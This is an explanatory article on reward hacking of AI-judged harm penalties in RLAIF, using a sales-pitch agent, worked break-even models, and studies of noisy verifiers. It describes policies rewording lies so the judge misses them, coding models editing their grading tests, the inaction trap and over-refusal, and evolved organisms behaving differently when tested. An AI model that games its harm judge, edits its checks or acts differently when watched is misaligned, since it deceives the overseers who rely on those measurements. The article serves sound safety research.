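# Reward hacking of learned harm penalties in reinforcement learning from AI feedback

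## Harm penalties learned from AI feedback

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. It can happen when developers train a language model with a reward for completing a task and a penalty for causing harm along the way. Because people cannot read millions of outputs, the developers use a second AI model to detect harm. This detector makes mistakes, so training can produce a model that completes the task and avoids the penalty but is as harmful as before.

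A company might train a language model to write sales pitches, rewarding it when a customer buys and penalizing it when a judge finds a false claim about the product. The judge is another language model that scores outputs or flags them as harmful. The company wants fewer false claims, but the penalty applies only to those the judge finds.

Some evidence suggests that training a model only to win sales pushes it towards falsehood. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama and Qwen, to write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and training pushed each model towards the winning ones. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, then checked the pitches against the product descriptions. In one set-up, the trained Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and its misrepresentation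 rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch described a watch case as "silicone", a material that was not in the product description.

That is a small rise, roughly three extra false pitches across 1,024 test products. Qwen's rate also rose, from 0.91% to 1.43%, in a run that barely improved its sales, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to better selling. The changes were larger and less consistent for social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen under one training method and fell for Llama. El and Zou used no harm penalty, and they fine-tuned on winning pitches instead of running reinforcement learning. Their experiment is about the pressure toward harmful output that a penalty would have to counteract.

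### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Researchers call the model being trained a policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes some outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These steps then repeat with the adjusted policy. The policy learns from the scores of pitches it happened to write, without being shown how to write better ones. If one of those pitches uses a trick that no designer thought of and scores well, training can make the trick more common.

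A score of 7 means little until one knows what the policy usually gets. Some algorithms train an extra network to predict that. Group-relative training does without one: it samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), which builds on the best-known version of the method, gives the comparison as

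advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Outputs above the group average become likelier and outputs below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) explains. If every output in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal fades.

### AI models in place of human raters

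Harm, unlike a sale, is usually hard to score, and the older solution is to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output the raters would prefer. The reward model then scores outputs. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also use AI feedback, which is scores or preferences from an AI model instead of a human rater. Training on this feedback is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The first RLAIF project was Constitutional AI, in 2022.

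In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a language model instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and asked which response was better. They used the probabilities the model assigned to answering "1" or "2" as the label. Because the order of the candidates could change the answer, especially with smaller models, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on the labels and used it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

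A reward model of this sort goes stale during training because it learned from the early policy's outputs, and the later policy writes different ones. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a direct version, in which the language model rates each output from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. This avoids the staleness, but the policy still trains against any blind spots the rating model has.

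Human evaluators judged 88% of dialogue responses harmless after RLAIF, against 76% after RLHF and 64% for the starting model. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The AI training signal did not include the evaluators' ratings, so they are decent evidence that harm really fell. But the harmlessness runs rewarded only harmlessness. The policy had no competing goal, such as making sales, and an unhelpful response could still count as harmless.

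The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing a human's probability of preferring one output with an AI's. The outcome then depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training acts on the mismatch. For a harm detector, two rates describe the mismatch. The detection rate is the share of harmful behaviour that the penalty catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it punishes.

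### Putting task and harm into one number

The simplest way to combine the two aims is a subtraction:

total reward = task reward − λ × recorded penalty

The task reward is the part of the signal given for completing the task. The recorded penalty is the amount of harm that the penalty's own detector registers during training, and λ (lambda) is a weight that the developers choose. The harm penalty is the entire subtracted term. True harm, the harm the developers want to reduce, does not appear in the formula, and to estimate it they need a measure that they did not use in training.

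Here is an invented group of four pitches for the same product, with a reward of 1 for a sale, a penalty of 1 for a flag, and λ = 1.

| Pitch | Sale | False claim | Flag from the judge | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| B | yes | no | no | 1 | +1 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 0 | −1 |
| D | yes | yes | no | 1 | +1 |

Training reinforces the honest sale (B) and the undetected lie (D) equally. Increasing the penalty weight λ does not help, because it only penalizes detected lies more. When λ is doubled, the detected lie (C) falls further, but B and D both stay at about +0.9.

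The penalty can still work when the judge misses some lies. If nothing in the wording separates caught lies from missed ones, the policy cannot learn one kind without the other, so punishing the caught lies makes both less frequent. Whether lying increases the total reward then depends on the detection rate, the penalty's weight and the extra sales that a lie brings in. The penalty can fail when missed lies differ from caught ones in a way that training can pick up. For example, if the judge catches "waterproof" but misses "built for the rain", the policy can switch to the second phrase and mislead as many customers as before.

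In group-relative training, the penalty affects what the policy learns only on prompts where the judge flags some outputs and not others. If the judge flags all four pitches, it subtracts the same amount from each, so they compare as they would with no penalty. The same is true if it flags none.

Developers need not fix λ by hand. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model, which is a model trained on examples to output a harmfulness score. (Their labels came from crowdworkers, not from an AI, but the structure is the same.) They asked for the highest average reward that keeps average cost under a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective as

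reward − λ × (cost − limit)

with λ changing during the run. When measured cost goes over the limit, λ grows, and when cost falls below it, λ shrinks. Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid the risk that a fixed ratio overemphasises one aim at the expense of the other. It is a sensible answer to a badly chosen weight. It does nothing about a cost model that misses harm, and may make matters worse, since λ responds to recorded cost: if the policy finds harmful outputs that the cost model scores as safe, the weight relaxes as though the harm had gone.

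Most such set-ups also include a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's outputs statistically close to those of the starting model. (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents the standard problem as maximising reward minus a weighted KL divergence, while keeping average cost under a limit. The penalty is there because reinforcement learning is a very strong optimiser. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes policies that learned to repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gave those words high scores. The KL penalty discourages that sort of gibberish because it is far from what the starting model would produce.

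The KL penalty may do little to prevent small lies. It depends on the statistical distance from the reference model, regardless of whether the change is harmful. Claiming that a product is made of silicone when its description doesn't mention the material changes only a word or two of an otherwise ordinary sales pitch, so the penalty can be small.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A judge's flags may track false claims very well in pitches that nobody has optimised against the judge, but training on those flags applies the pressure Goodhart described, so they will tend to track false claims less well.

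Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens, given here with the sales agent as the example:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the pitches with the cleanest record include more than their share of those that the judge misread.
- **Extremal:** pushing a measure to an extreme leads into territory where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as when pitches stop resembling anything on which the developers tested the judge.
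- **Causal:** changing the measure need not change the goal, so if false pitches tend to be full of superlatives and the judge reacts to superlatives, removing them lowers the flags and leaves the false claims standing.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with aims of its own exploits the measure, as a policy would if it worked out how the judge reads and worded its lies to suit.

The variants often occur together and can be hard to tell apart in a training run. A policy may produce wording that gets past the judge because it reasons about the judge, or because training reinforced wording that happened to score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its results on the grounds that the models involved were not powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its findings might break down once models were. That caution was warranted, since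 by 2025 coding models were editing the tests that graded them.

### The failure in three curves

Three trends over a training run define the failure: task success rises, the recorded penalty falls or stays low, and true harm does not fall.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen with no fault visible in the training log. At the start, 20% of pitches contain a false claim and the judge catches 70% of those, so it flags 14% of all pitches. By the end, 20% of pitches still contain a false claim, but the wording has shifted and the judge catches only 20% of those, so it flags 4% of all pitches. Meanwhile, the sales rate has risen from 30% to 45%. Someone who looked only at sales and flags would conclude that the model had become better at selling and had mostly stopped making false claims.

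The third curve is the most expensive to measure because people, or a detector not used in training, must check a sample of pitches against the facts. A second AI judge is cheaper, but it will repeat the first judge's mistakes if it has the same blind spots. El and Zou had human evaluators check their GPT-4o detector for a similar reason.

"Does not fall" covers both harm that stays level and harm that grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. A judge that is slightly wrong about many pitches is therefore a different problem from one that is nearly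 always right but occasionally passes an outrageous one.

The definition leaves out partial success. If flags drop by 80% and false claims by 30%, the drop in flags overstates the improvement, but the penalty has still helped.

Three other outcomes can look similar from a distance:

| Outcome | Task success | Recorded penalty | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking of the harm penalty | rises | falls or stays low | level or rising |
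| Over-optimisation of the task reward | rises, then falls, while the task score keeps climbing | varies | varies |
| Penalty too small to matter | rises | level or rising | level or rising |
| Inaction trap | falls or never improves | falls | falls |

In over-optimisation, performance on the task itself gets worse. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which the training reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. For example, a sales agent trained on simulated customers might learn pitches that score well in the simulation but that real shoppers ignore. The error is in how the task is measured, and it can occur without any harm penalty.

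When the penalty is too small, the failure is visible in the log. The judge flags the false claims, but the policy keeps making them because the reward for a sale exceeds the penalty for a flag. The obvious fix is to raise λ, but this can backfire against reward hacking because it increases the incentive to use wording that the judge misses.

In the inaction trap, a policy avoids a penalty by no longer attempting the task. The sales agent writes "See the product page for details", makes no false claims, and sells nothing. This is a different failure because true harm does fall. The counterpart in chat assistants is over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests because refusing safely avoids the penalty. Lambert gives the example of a 2023 chat model that would not explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill", though he attributes such cases to developers'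 data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training. False alarms make the trap worse. If the judge also flags a good share of the honest pitches, selling honestly lowers the agent's reward too, and the bland non-pitch starts to look like the best option.

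## When an imperfect penalty changes behaviour: a worked model

A penalty can make the sales agent honest, leave it lying or reduce it to bland non-pitches, depending on a few numbers. The agent has three options for each pitch: lie, which makes a sale with probability q_h (h for harmful); describe the product honestly, which makes a sale with probability q_s (s for safe); or write "See the product page for details", which never sells and is never flagged. A sale adds r to the agent's reward and a flag subtracts λ. The judge flags a share d of the lies (the detection rate) and a share f of the honest pitches (the false-alarm rate).

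| Option | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Lie | q_h r − λd |
| Honest pitch | q_s r − λf |
| Non-pitch | 0 |

Training pushes the policy towards whichever option pays best on average, so comparing the rows predicts roughly where it will end up.

### The break-even condition

Lying pays better than honesty whenever

(q_h − q_s) r > λ(d − f)

The left side is the extra income from lying, and the right side is the extra penalty. The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If a judge flags 90% of lies and 90% of honest pitches, the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer honesty, however large λ is.

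Honest selling must also beat doing nothing, which it does only while

λ < q_s r / f

Therefore, if lying sells better than honesty and the judge flags lies more often than honest pitches, λ has a floor of (q_h − q_s) r / (d − f) and a ceiling of q_s r / f. The following examples compare two judges at r = 1, q_h = 0.9 and q_s = 0.5.

| | Good judge | Poor judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate d | 0.9 | 0.3 |
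| False-alarm rate f | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Floor for λ | about 0.47 | 4 |
| Ceiling for λ | 10 | 2.5 |

With the good judge, any λ between about 0.47 and 10 makes honesty the best option, so developers don't need to set it precisely. With the poor judge, no λ does, because an honest pitch beats a lie only when λ is above 4 and beats a non-pitch only when λ is below 2.5. At λ = 2, a lie earns 0.3 on average and an honest pitch 0.1. At λ = 3.5, a lie earns −0.15, an honest pitch −0.2 and a non-pitch 0. The best option changes from lying to a non-pitch at λ = 3.

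A little algebra shows when a working weight exists. The floor is below the ceiling exactly when

d / f > q_h / q_s

This condition means that lies must draw more flags per sale than honest pitches do. The ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate must exceed 1.8, so the good judge passes easily with 18 and the poor judge fails with 1.5. The condition does not depend on r, the value of a sale, so developers cannot fix a poor judge by raising the reward for sales. They would have to raise its detection rate above 0.36 or cut its false-alarm rate below about 0.17. Even then, the range of working weights could be narrow. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.2, for example, λ must lie between 2 and 2.5. If no weight works, methods that cap average recorded harm and adjust λ automatically cannot find one either.

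Developers could also charge the agent for non-pitches. A charge of c raises the ceiling on λ to (q_s r + c) / f, so with the poor judge, any charge above 0.3 leaves a range of λ in which an honest pitch earns the most. At c = 0.4 and λ = 4.2, a lie earns −0.36, an honest pitch −0.34 and a non-pitch −0.40. The honest pitch leads by only 0.02, and if the detection rate fell from 30% to 29%, the lie would earn the most again.

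The quantity d − f also appears in research on noisy answer checkers. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses group-relative training in which a checker's verdict is the whole reward. The result depends on how often the checker accepts good outputs minus how often it accepts bad ones, which equals d − f. If d − f is positive, bad outputs die out and the checker's mistakes only slow training. When it is 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. If it is negative, bad outputs take over. The researchers saw the same switch when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards.

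That result holds for a mediocre judge only when no other reward competes with the penalty. If lying also increases sales, d − f must exceed (q_h − q_s) r / λ, not just zero. The poor judge, with d − f = 0.1, would eventually eliminate lies in Rad and colleagues' setting, but in this model it cannot do so without also eliminating sales.

The break-even condition is exact for average reward, but group-relative training also divides by each group's standard deviation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) points out that equal average rewards need not produce equal average advantages after this division. The threshold in a real run may therefore differ somewhat from the calculated one.

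### Trading one lie for another

So far, the judge has been equally likely to flag every lie. Suppose instead that the agent can tell outright lies ("waterproof"), which the judge flags 95% of the time, or give misleading hints ("built for the rain"), which it flags 10% of the time. Both sell 90% of the time and mislead customers equally. Honest pitches still sell 50% of the time, the judge never flags them, and r = λ = 1. On average, an outright lie then earns −0.05, an honest pitch 0.50 and a hint 0.80.

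Before training, the agent lies outright in 40% of its pitches and is honest in the rest. It makes a sale with 66% of its pitches, and the judge flags 38% of them. After training, every pitch uses hints. Sales rise to 90% and flags fall to 10%, but the share of misleading pitches rises from 40% to 100%.

Between those two points, training looks good for a while. Training can only reinforce hints if the policy sometimes writes one, so we assume that hints make up 0.4% of the initial pitches and outright lies make up 39.6%. In a common idealisation of training, which Rad and colleagues also discuss, each step multiplies an option's probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Under that rule, the run goes as follows, with time in arbitrary units.

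| Training time | Sales | Flags | Misleading pitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 38% | 40% |
| 6 | 52% | 3% | 6% |
| 15 | 65% | 4% | 38% |
| 30 | 89% | 10% | 98% |

At first the penalty works. Outright lies disappear, honest pitches replace them, and an audit at time 6 would find a large, real improvement. But hints earn more reward than honest pitches, so their share keeps growing. By time 15, misleading pitches are nearly back to their starting level, although flags are at about a tenth of their own starting level.

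Testing the judge before training would not have revealed this problem. Hints are only 1% of the misleading pitches at the start, so the judge catches about 94% of the deception in the agent's early output. By the end of training it catches 10%. The judge is the same, but its detection rate is an average over the harms a particular policy commits, and training changes the policy.

A larger λ would help in this example. Honest pitches earn more than hints once λ exceeds 4, and without false alarms λ has no upper limit. False alarms quickly narrow the workable range. If the judge flagged 5% of honest pitches, λ would have to lie between 8 and 10, and at 6% no value would work. The policy needs only one profitable wording that the judge rarely catches, and undetected cheating stayed profitable in this way in at least one real coding run.

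Without any penalty, outright lies and hints would have earned the same reward, and the agent would still have ended up misleading everyone. The penalty changed the kind of deception but not the final amount. If hints misled customers more badly than outright lies, customers would be worse off with the penalty than without it.

### Random mistakes and blind spots

The substitution example helps to make sense of experiments that seem to disagree about how much error training can tolerate. Plesner and colleagues trained the model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and flipped the results of its tests at random. With 20% of results flipped, final performance was within one percentage point of a clean run, and at 30% it was within about two. It dropped substantially at 40%. (The uncertainty is wider than those figures suggest. At 20%, the data fit anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of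 1.8.)

The main experiments used noise that is easy to analyse. With probability p, it reverses every test result for a whole group of outputs, which reverses all their advantages. The average learning signal shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its noise-free size, but it points in the right direction as long as p is below one half.

This noise is much less harmful than a persistent blind spot. The researchers drew it afresh each time the model encountered a problem, so no trick could reliably escape the tests, and they state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in both how often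 they erred and in what way, so the cause of the gap between them is unclear.

Errors do more damage when they are systematic, meaning that they recur on particular outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which systematic false acceptances, unlike random ones, led to anything from disappointing plateaus to collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, describes a case in which a language-model judge was susceptible to the opening phrases of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". It adds that a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach the outputs that trigger it. In the sales example, the policy can do so because hints make up 0.4% of its early output.

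*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) recommends that audits check whether the wrong answers a checker accepts are ones the model already produces across many prompts. For the sales agent, an audit would look for a misleading phrase that works for raincoats, watches and headphones. Because the same parameters produce every pitch, reinforcing the phrase for one product can make it more common in pitches for the others.

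Missed harm also seems to do more damage than false alarms. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against several degraded checkers while an exact checker scored every output. As the rate at which checkers chose the worse of two answers rose, the gap between the training reward and the exact checker's score grew 2.3 times as steeply for checkers that erred towards acceptance as for those that erred towards rejection. All of these studies concern checkers of answers, so applying them to harm judges is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a judge that passes a misleading pitch plays the same part in training as a checker that passes a wrong answer.

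### A penalty that no policy could hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the question of whether a penalty can be imperfect and still completely safe to optimise. It compares a true reward with a proxy reward that stands in for it. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the true reward and the proxy rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

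In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that gives a reward only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

In that example, the robot either cleans a room or does not, but a language model can also shift its probabilities by tiny amounts. For policies that can vary this way, the researchers prove a much stricter condition. Unless the proxy or the true reward is constant, the pair is unhackable only if both rank every policy in exactly the same order. The proof works because average reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in even slightly different directions, they rank some pair of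 policies differently. Considering only policies with high proxy scores does not avoid the problem. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

This standard is very demanding for a penalty added to a correct task reward. Suppose two wordings are equally harmful and equally profitable, but the judge catches one slightly more often. Their true rewards are equal but their total rewards differ, so the pair is hackable at any λ above zero.

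But training with a hackable penalty can still produce an honest policy. Take the good judge with λ = 1, and suppose that each lie does harm worth 1. One policy writes 10% honest pitches and 90% non-pitches, for an average total reward of 0.045 and an average true reward of 0.05. Another writes 20% honest pitches and 80% lies, which doubles the total reward to 0.09 but lowers the true reward to 0.02. Because the total reward can rise while the true reward falls, this pair of rewards is hackable. Even so, an honest pitch earns more total reward than a lie, so a policy that kept improving would end up entirely honest. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict" and warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

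*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict. By this test, whether the agent that learned to hint was hacking depends on how much weight the true reward gives to a misleading pitch. Sales rose by 24 percentage points and misleading pitches by 60, so the true reward fell only if a misleading pitch counts for more than 0.4 of a sale. Tracking harm separately from task success removes the need to agree on that weight.

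### Harms that the penalty leaves out

A judge that checks for false claims may ignore other harms entirely, such as pressuring customers to buy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but its designers reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being for more revenue and engagement. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

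Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. That may be tolerable if the minimum is not very bad. But total value can fall below any given level if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving too far in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are one way to meet the second condition. The model also assumes optimisation to the limit, which no real training run achieves.

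A harm that the penalty omits has a detection rate of zero, so the task reward alone determines how much of it the policy causes. The omitted harms to worry about are therefore those that help with the task. If pressuring customers increases sales, training will produce more pressure, and penalising lies could speed this up by reducing the reward for lying, a rival sales technique. A correct task reward will discourage pressure without any penalty if it puts customers off.

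The model also suggests two remedies. The first is to prevent the agent from changing the attributes that the proxy omits. Every gain on the proxy is then a true gain, but nobody has a reliable way to impose that limit when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. The proof that this works requires that the agent changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision and never destroys something valuable without gaining from it. If the agent might destroy value for no gain, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately.

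For a harm penalty, revising the objective means updating the judge on recent outputs before the policy has moved far. At time 6 in the substitution example, only 6% of pitches are misleading, but more than half of those are hints. Someone who read a sample of pitches at that stage could add examples of hints to the judge's training data.

### Rare, enormous errors

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, can also limit the shift towards hints. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β has the same form as the rows of the substitution table, with 1/β in place of training time. A β of about 0.17 would hold the agent near the second row, with 6% misleading pitches, while a β of about 0.03 would let it reach the last row. The penalty works better when hints are rare at the start. If they made up 4% of the initial pitches instead of 0.4%, with outright lies at 36%,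 the stronger penalty would leave 30% of pitches misleading. *Wrong the Same Way* notes that training in practice often uses little or no KL penalty.

Some errors in a proxy reward can be exploited under any KL penalty. In the 2024 conference paper *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso split a proxy reward into true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that very large values are not especially rare, a policy can gain arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with no improvement in quality.

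A policy can exploit a reward model's errors by occasionally producing an output whose score is far too high. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives some strange output a score of one million. A policy that writes this output once in a million attempts, and otherwise behaves exactly as before, gains one point of average reward. As the mistaken scores get larger, the policy needs such outputs less often for the same gain, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, its KL divergence from the original policy shrinks towards zero.

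If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL) and raised reward by less than 0.03, far too little to justify the divergence. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

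Combining a correct task reward with a fixed penalty per flag rules out this extreme failure. A missed lie saves the agent at most λ, so no single output can earn an enormous undeserved reward. The risk returns if developers instead subtract a cost model's raw score from the task reward. If the cost model gives some odd text a hugely negative harmfulness score, subtracting that score adds a large bonus, which the policy could collect by occasionally writing the text. Setting negative scores to zero prevents this.

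Capping large penalties is less obviously wise. If every flag carries the same penalty, the agent has no more reason to avoid a lie that could kill someone than a lie about the colour of a strap. Kwa and colleagues similarly worry that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge losses into account. Bounded errors can also do a lot of damage, as in the substitution example, where no error on a single pitch is larger than 1.

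### Errors that do no damage

Some mistakes by the judge make no difference to training, and a few speed it up. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly the true reward rises when a policy trains on an imperfect one. They found that an error is usually benign if the wrongly scored output still earns less than the policy's initial average, because training does not favour such outputs. For example, if the judge misses a lie that fails to sell, the lie earns 0 instead of −1. The agent in the substitution example starts with an average of 0.28, so training discourages the lie either way.

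Errors on outputs that are very rare at the start are also benign, according to Shang and colleagues. Their guarantee covers a fixed amount of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the outputs have to be. This is consistent with the example, where hints began at 0.4% of pitches and still hardly mattered at time 6, but grew to nearly all pitches with more training.

Some errors are beneficial because training increases an output's probability according to both its advantage and how common it already is. A common output of middling quality can therefore gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. Once the policy writes little else, learning almost stops, and Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. In one demonstration, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy got stuck on the mediocre output. When the researchers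 wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy went directly to the best one.

False alarms could therefore help if they penalised bland, harmless pitches that sell only occasionally, because they would push the agent towards honest pitches that sell well. The false alarms that cause the inaction trap penalise those honest pitches instead.

The same quirk is a reason to set λ well above the floor. With the good judge and λ = 0.5, an honest pitch earns 0.475 and a lie earns 0.45, so honesty is the better choice. But an agent that begins with mostly lies, some non-pitches and very few honest pitches might keep lying for a long time, because lying is common and earns almost as much as honesty. At λ = 2, a lie earns −0.9, which removes the incentive to lie.

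These proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact knowledge of the average reward, so Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. They trained four small language models against 13 reward models and tried to predict which reward model would give the best results. An accuracy measure that did not penalise probably benign errors usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Accuracy on examples from the training data predicted the results much better than accuracy on a standard benchmark. Developers should therefore test a harm judge on the prompts they will train on, though even that score may not reliably predict how well the judge will work as a penalty.

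## Penalties gamed in simulations and games

Before anyone trained a language model using an AI judge of harm, researchers had collected dozens of examples of simulated robots, game-playing agents and evolving programs that exploited flaws in their objectives. Some avoided penalties, including ones designed solely to prevent damage.

### The catalogues

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several scattered lists into one, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and asked readers to submit more examples. She wanted clear hacks rather than solutions that were merely poor. By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries. *Specification gaming*, an article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) on DeepMind's website, uses some of them to illustrate causes of this behaviour, such as incomplete descriptions of the goal, bugs in simulators and errors in learned reward models.

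In digital evolution, programs reproduce with random changes and a selection rule decides which ones survive. The field has its own collection of anecdotes, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for submissions on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32 anecdotes.

Neither collection shows how often gaming happens, because a rate would require a count of all runs, including the uneventful ones that nobody writes up. People send in stories that surprised them, and they send more when a list is well known. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* mentions a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is a gap between what they meant to select and what they actually selected. That is the opinion of experienced people, but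 it ranks only surprises and leaves out the runs that went as planned. The anecdotes can establish that a kind of failure is possible, and often how it works.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the standard example of reward hacking, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. The error in this case was in how the task was measured, while other cases involve a penalty or a limit.

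### Escaping the penalty and keeping the behaviour

Some programs fell into the inaction trap, avoiding a bad result by doing nothing. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that played Nintendo games by trying to raise the numbers in the console's memory that had gone up when a person played. It was bad at Tetris, and just before the blocks reached the top of the screen it paused the game and left it paused. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar result from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping used none.

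Charles Ofria's digital organisms did something closer to reward hacking of a harm penalty. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and Ofria discovered that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

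Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. He fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

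The organisms evaded the test without any concept of it. Mutation produced variety and the test removed the mutants it detected replicating fast, so the only fast replicators left were those that looked slow when measured. Random behavior worked because the system tested each mutant only once. A single safety test before release has the same weakness, unlike a judge that scores outputs throughout training.

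### Penalties on side effects

A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they cannot list everything else the robot ought to leave alone. Some researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on unnecessary changes to the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the reward at each time step as

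task reward − β × deviation

where β is a weight, like λ for a harm penalty, and the deviation measures how far the current state of the world is from a baseline state. The designers choose the baseline and the measure. They do not need any examples of harm.

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a deviation even though the agent doesn't cause it. With two of the three measures they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat, a behavior they called interference.

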